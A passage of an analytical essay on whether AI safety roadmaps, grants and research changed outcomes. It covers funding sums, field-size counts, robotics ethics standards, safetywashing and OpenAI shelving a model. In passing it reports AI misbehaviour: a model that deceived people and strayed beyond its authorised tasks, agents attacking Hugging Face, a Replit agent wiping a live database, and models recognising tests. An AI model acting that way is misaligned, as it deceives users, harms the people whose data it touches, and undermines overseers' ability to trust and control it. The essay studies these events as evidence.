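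The link to NSF's later and larger programme is weaker. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for making machine-learning systems safe, and 11 projects received $10.9 million. In a notice for applicants, NSF (2023) listed failures it wanted to prevent, including "competently achieving unintended objectives" and unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions. Both are close to problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, which may reflect their influence or may only mean that the problems had become common knowledge. A shared funder is stronger evidence of a connection than the similar wording, since Open Philanthropy had helped pay for FLI's grants and also recommended $5 million for this programme. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

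Britain's AI Security Institute funds work based on its own plans, and its *Grants* page refers applicants to the problem books and research statements it has published. Its largest fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, awarded more than £27 million (about $36 million) to over 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would open that summer. But according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

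Private donors can now spend more than these public programmes. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded the month before. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution justifies it by AI's progress at theoretical work and the speed of AI companies, and names no outside roadmap.

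| Programme | Sum | Recipients | Link to a roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI grants, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 teams | Documented: FLI sent applicants to the 2015 priorities |
| NSF safe learning awards, 2023 | $10.9 million | 11 projects | Similar wording and a shared funder |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Over 60 projects | Run by an institute that publishes its own research agenda |
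| Resolution, 2026 | Up to $160 million | One organisation | None named |

These sums are small compared with the cost of developing AI. Bengio and colleagues expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy, which means roughly $500 billion or more. The Alignment Project and the Resolution grant total about $196 million, or about 0.04% of that investment, and the recipients will spend much of it after 2026. The comparison excludes AI companies' own spending on safety, and much of the $500 billion goes on buildings and chips. Even if the true amount spent on safety were 20 times as large, it would still be less than 1% of that investment.

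Money for safety may also rise and fall with the success of the companies under study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy overall if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Donors whose wealth consists of those shares can still fund critics of the companies, but a fall in share prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny, possibly just when the companies were cutting their own safety work. The reactor researchers of the 1960s faced this problem more directly, because the man who controlled their budget wanted to build something else.

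Advance funding can help in ways that no roadmap specifies. Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Donors had already paid for people who could study such an attack, so nobody had to recruit them first.

### Signatures and researchers

Russell and colleagues report 8,000 signatures on an open letter, but signing takes a minute, so the signatures don't show that 8,000 people changed their work. Their clearest effect was on Musk. The Future of Life Institute also credits its Puerto Rico conference with helping to bring concern about AI into the mainstream (*FLI 2015 Annual Report*, 2016). But the institute was judging its own event, and rapid AI progress and warnings from famous people in 2015 could also have raised concern.

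*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, contains one of the most recent counts of people working on AI safety. He estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical research and the rest worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. The growth came much sooner after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than after any roadmap.

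Counts of papers suggest a much larger field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. That is about 7,500 a year, or nearly seven a year for each of McAleese's 1,100 people, so the two sources must be counting different things. McAleese looked mainly for organisations that work on safety, whereas the Observatory included research on subjects such as fairness and reliability by people who may not call themselves safety researchers. People can cite McAleese's figure to argue that the field is neglected or the Observatory's to argue that it is thriving, but by both counts safety is a small part of AI research.

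### Standards and law after the 2006 robotics roadmap

Veruggio's 2006 roadmap had no grant programme behind it, so its influence has to be judged by what roboticists and governments did next. Soon afterwards, he reported in a short article, *Model behaviour*, that South Korea was drafting an ethical charter for robots and that Japan was working on guidelines. He wrote that these efforts "follow" the European project, which could mean that they took it as a model or only that they came later. He gave no evidence that the Korean or Japanese drafters had used the roadmap. He also thought a charter was premature, because roboticists were still working out what the questions were. South Korea's 2008 law on intelligent robots provided for an ethics charter, but that does not show that manufacturers followed one.

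The IEEE's technical committee on roboethics is clearly connected to the roadmap because Veruggio chaired the committee. This shows that the same people kept working on the subject, which is useful, but not that the roadmap convinced anyone new. Praise from the roadmap's early admirers doesn't show this either. A roboticist who had worked on military and entertainment robots called it "some evidence of progress" in Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, but he was writing as a member of the roboethics community.

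The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016, is a guide to identifying ethical hazards in robots and reducing the risks. It covers much of the same ground as the 2006 Genoa roadmap. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) present the Genoa roadmap, an IEEE guideline by more than 250 experts, and BS 8611 as steps in the same discussion. They don't report that either of the later documents drew on the roadmap, so their account isn't evidence that it influenced BS 8611.

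In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked for a register of advanced robots, a black-box recorder, and a code of conduct under which researchers would observe the precautionary principle. Veruggio's contributors had recommended serial numbers, black boxes and the same principle 11 years earlier. But the list of sources at the start of the resolution doesn't include their roadmap, though it does include the Parliament's own study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems. The idea of a recorder could also have come from air crash investigations. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose laws, but it was not binding.

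The clearest documented use of the 2006 roadmap is in a later roadmap by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, which grew out of a 2023 seminar in Germany and cites the earlier one as part of its history. They go further than Veruggio by trying to identify which groups might fill each gap in knowledge. They also admit that most of them work in rich Western countries and that they did not cover the law. Roadmaps that mainly inspire more roadmaps can sustain interest in a subject, but they don't make people safer until someone changes the robots themselves.

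### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes that explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

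OpenAI ran tests, got a bad result and gave up a planned product, which is the kind of outcome roadmaps are written to encourage. Shelving a model costs a company more than publishing principles does, so the decision is good evidence that alignment research can affect what reaches the public. It is weaker evidence that the public ended up safer, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

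The published evidence doesn't show that any roadmap led to the decision, and OpenAI hasn't named one as a reason. Indirect links are plausible, since OpenAI researchers helped write the 2016 paper and took part in the Singapore meetings, and the roadmaps asked for tests of this sort. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, which gave the company a much more immediate reason to be strict. If the attack was the cause, the decision is an example of learning from failure. The tests themselves might still have come from advance research, because developers can't apply a strict standard to behaviour that nobody has learned to measure. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing where its tests came from and when it set the threshold.

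### Does research take the place of rules?

Critics of safety research worry that a government or company can answer calls for a law or a pause by pointing to its research programme. Schindler made this complaint about acid rain. In AI, the strongest support for the complaint comes from Open Philanthropy, which supported the research. In its 2015 account of the FLI grants, it worried that attention to AI risks might bring "counterproductive regulation", and it expected that funding such work would, on balance, make this less likely. Open Philanthropy was not trying to prevent all regulation, and bad rules are worth avoiding, but a critic can fairly ask who would decide which rules were counterproductive.

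Britain shows how far research can go without legal force. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access has been under threat. Because it depends on the goodwill of the developers it examines, it has a reason to avoid offending them. A developer can also refuse to share an embarrassing model, which would leave the country that most needs the test result without it.

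Defenders reply that rules can't be enforced without tests, and that a pause without research only postpones the danger. FLI, which organised the 2015 grants, has asked for both research and a pause. In March 2023 it published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. No leading developer paused in response. Bengio and colleagues also want standards and policies to keep pace with scientific progress.

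The reply shows that research and rules are compatible, but the critics object to how politicians use research. This is difficult to measure because a government that funds research and passes no law might have passed none anyway. The complaint would be stronger if officials cited unfinished research to justify rejecting a particular rule. A funder could reduce the risk by agreeing with regulators in advance on how they will respond to bad results, as Congress did with the ozone layer.

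### Does safety research make AI more capable?

A second complaint is that much "safety" research makes AI more powerful, or measures how powerful it already is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure capability. They gave dozens of language models a set of common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined the results into a single capability score, the weighted sum on which the models differed most, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

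Scores on several popular safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was only about 0.2 for a measure of whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, capability had a correlation of about 0.9 with hazardous knowledge, so more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

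Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 70 on a truthfulness test, up from 60 for the old one. If general improvement alone would have raised the score to 69, the safety team can claim credit for only one of the ten points. Reporting only the ten-point rise would pass off ordinary progress as safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report how strongly each benchmark correlates with capability.

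In their method, a high correlation with capability suggests only that a property will improve without special funding. The property can still be valuable, because a truthful model is better than an untruthful one whatever the reason. The correlation also can't show whether safety research speeds up AI, since it compares finished models and not the projects that produced them. And if stronger models get better at recognising tests, as peralice's results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest, some safety scores will improve with capability while behaviour in ordinary use doesn't.

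The best-known case of safety research speeding up AI is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects in FLI's 2015 competition, developed the method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei. They published it in 2017 as a way to give a system goals that nobody can write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, and companies then invested far more in AI. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that others would soon have developed something similar, that the research had sped up AI only modestly, and that researchers needed this simple method before they could study better ones. Nobody can check the first two claims, but the third has held up fairly well,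 since many later proposals for supervising AI build on human feedback.

Later research also found that safety training can make models less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that the models then reasoned less well. Safety work therefore doesn't always advance capability, and a developer may have a commercial reason to avoid safety work that doesn't.

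Funders now openly promote the commercial benefits of this research. UK ministers presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to remove barriers to adopting AI, and Bengio and colleagues describe research on reliable agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". This supports the critics, because more reliable agents will be given more jobs, including some they shouldn't have. But commercial value also gives companies a reason to use the research, and a funder who avoided it entirely would be left with methods that developers have little incentive to adopt. FLI's 2015 rule, which excluded projects aimed at making AI more capable, is a sensible minimum, though it would not have excluded work on human feedback, which was aimed at controlling AI.

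### Methods that nobody uses

A third criticism is that researchers keep looking for new methods while companies ignore the ones they have. Bengio and colleagues largely agree, concluding in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. This is more credible coming from researchers in a document meant to attract research funding. However, they don't say how many incidents they mean or what counts as preventable.

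In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, wiped a software company's data. The agent could alter the customer's live database while it was still developing the software. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which software engineers had done for decades, so preventing the loss required no new discoveries about AI. It is less clear that existing methods would have prevented the swarm's attack on Hugging Face. Tighter isolation might have stopped the agents from communicating, but OpenAI believed that it had already isolated them.

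Such judgements are easier after an accident than before it, because a developer has hundreds of possible precautions and can't know which one it will need. Some methods also work in a laboratory but fail in a product with millions of users, or block so many harmless requests that customers leave. A fair test would be to ask engineers, for each of a list of recent incidents, whether a precaution existed at the time, whether any company already used it in a similar product, and what it would have cost. If most of the precautions existed, were already in use and would have cost very little, extra money would do more good if spent on inspections than on laboratory research.

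Researchers can encourage companies to adopt precautions by making them cheaper and easier to install. They can also find out which ones work in real products, since a company can more easily justify ignoring a method that nobody has tested at scale. But a company won't use a precaution that costs more than it expects to lose from an accident unless customers, insurers, courts or regulators give it another reason to.
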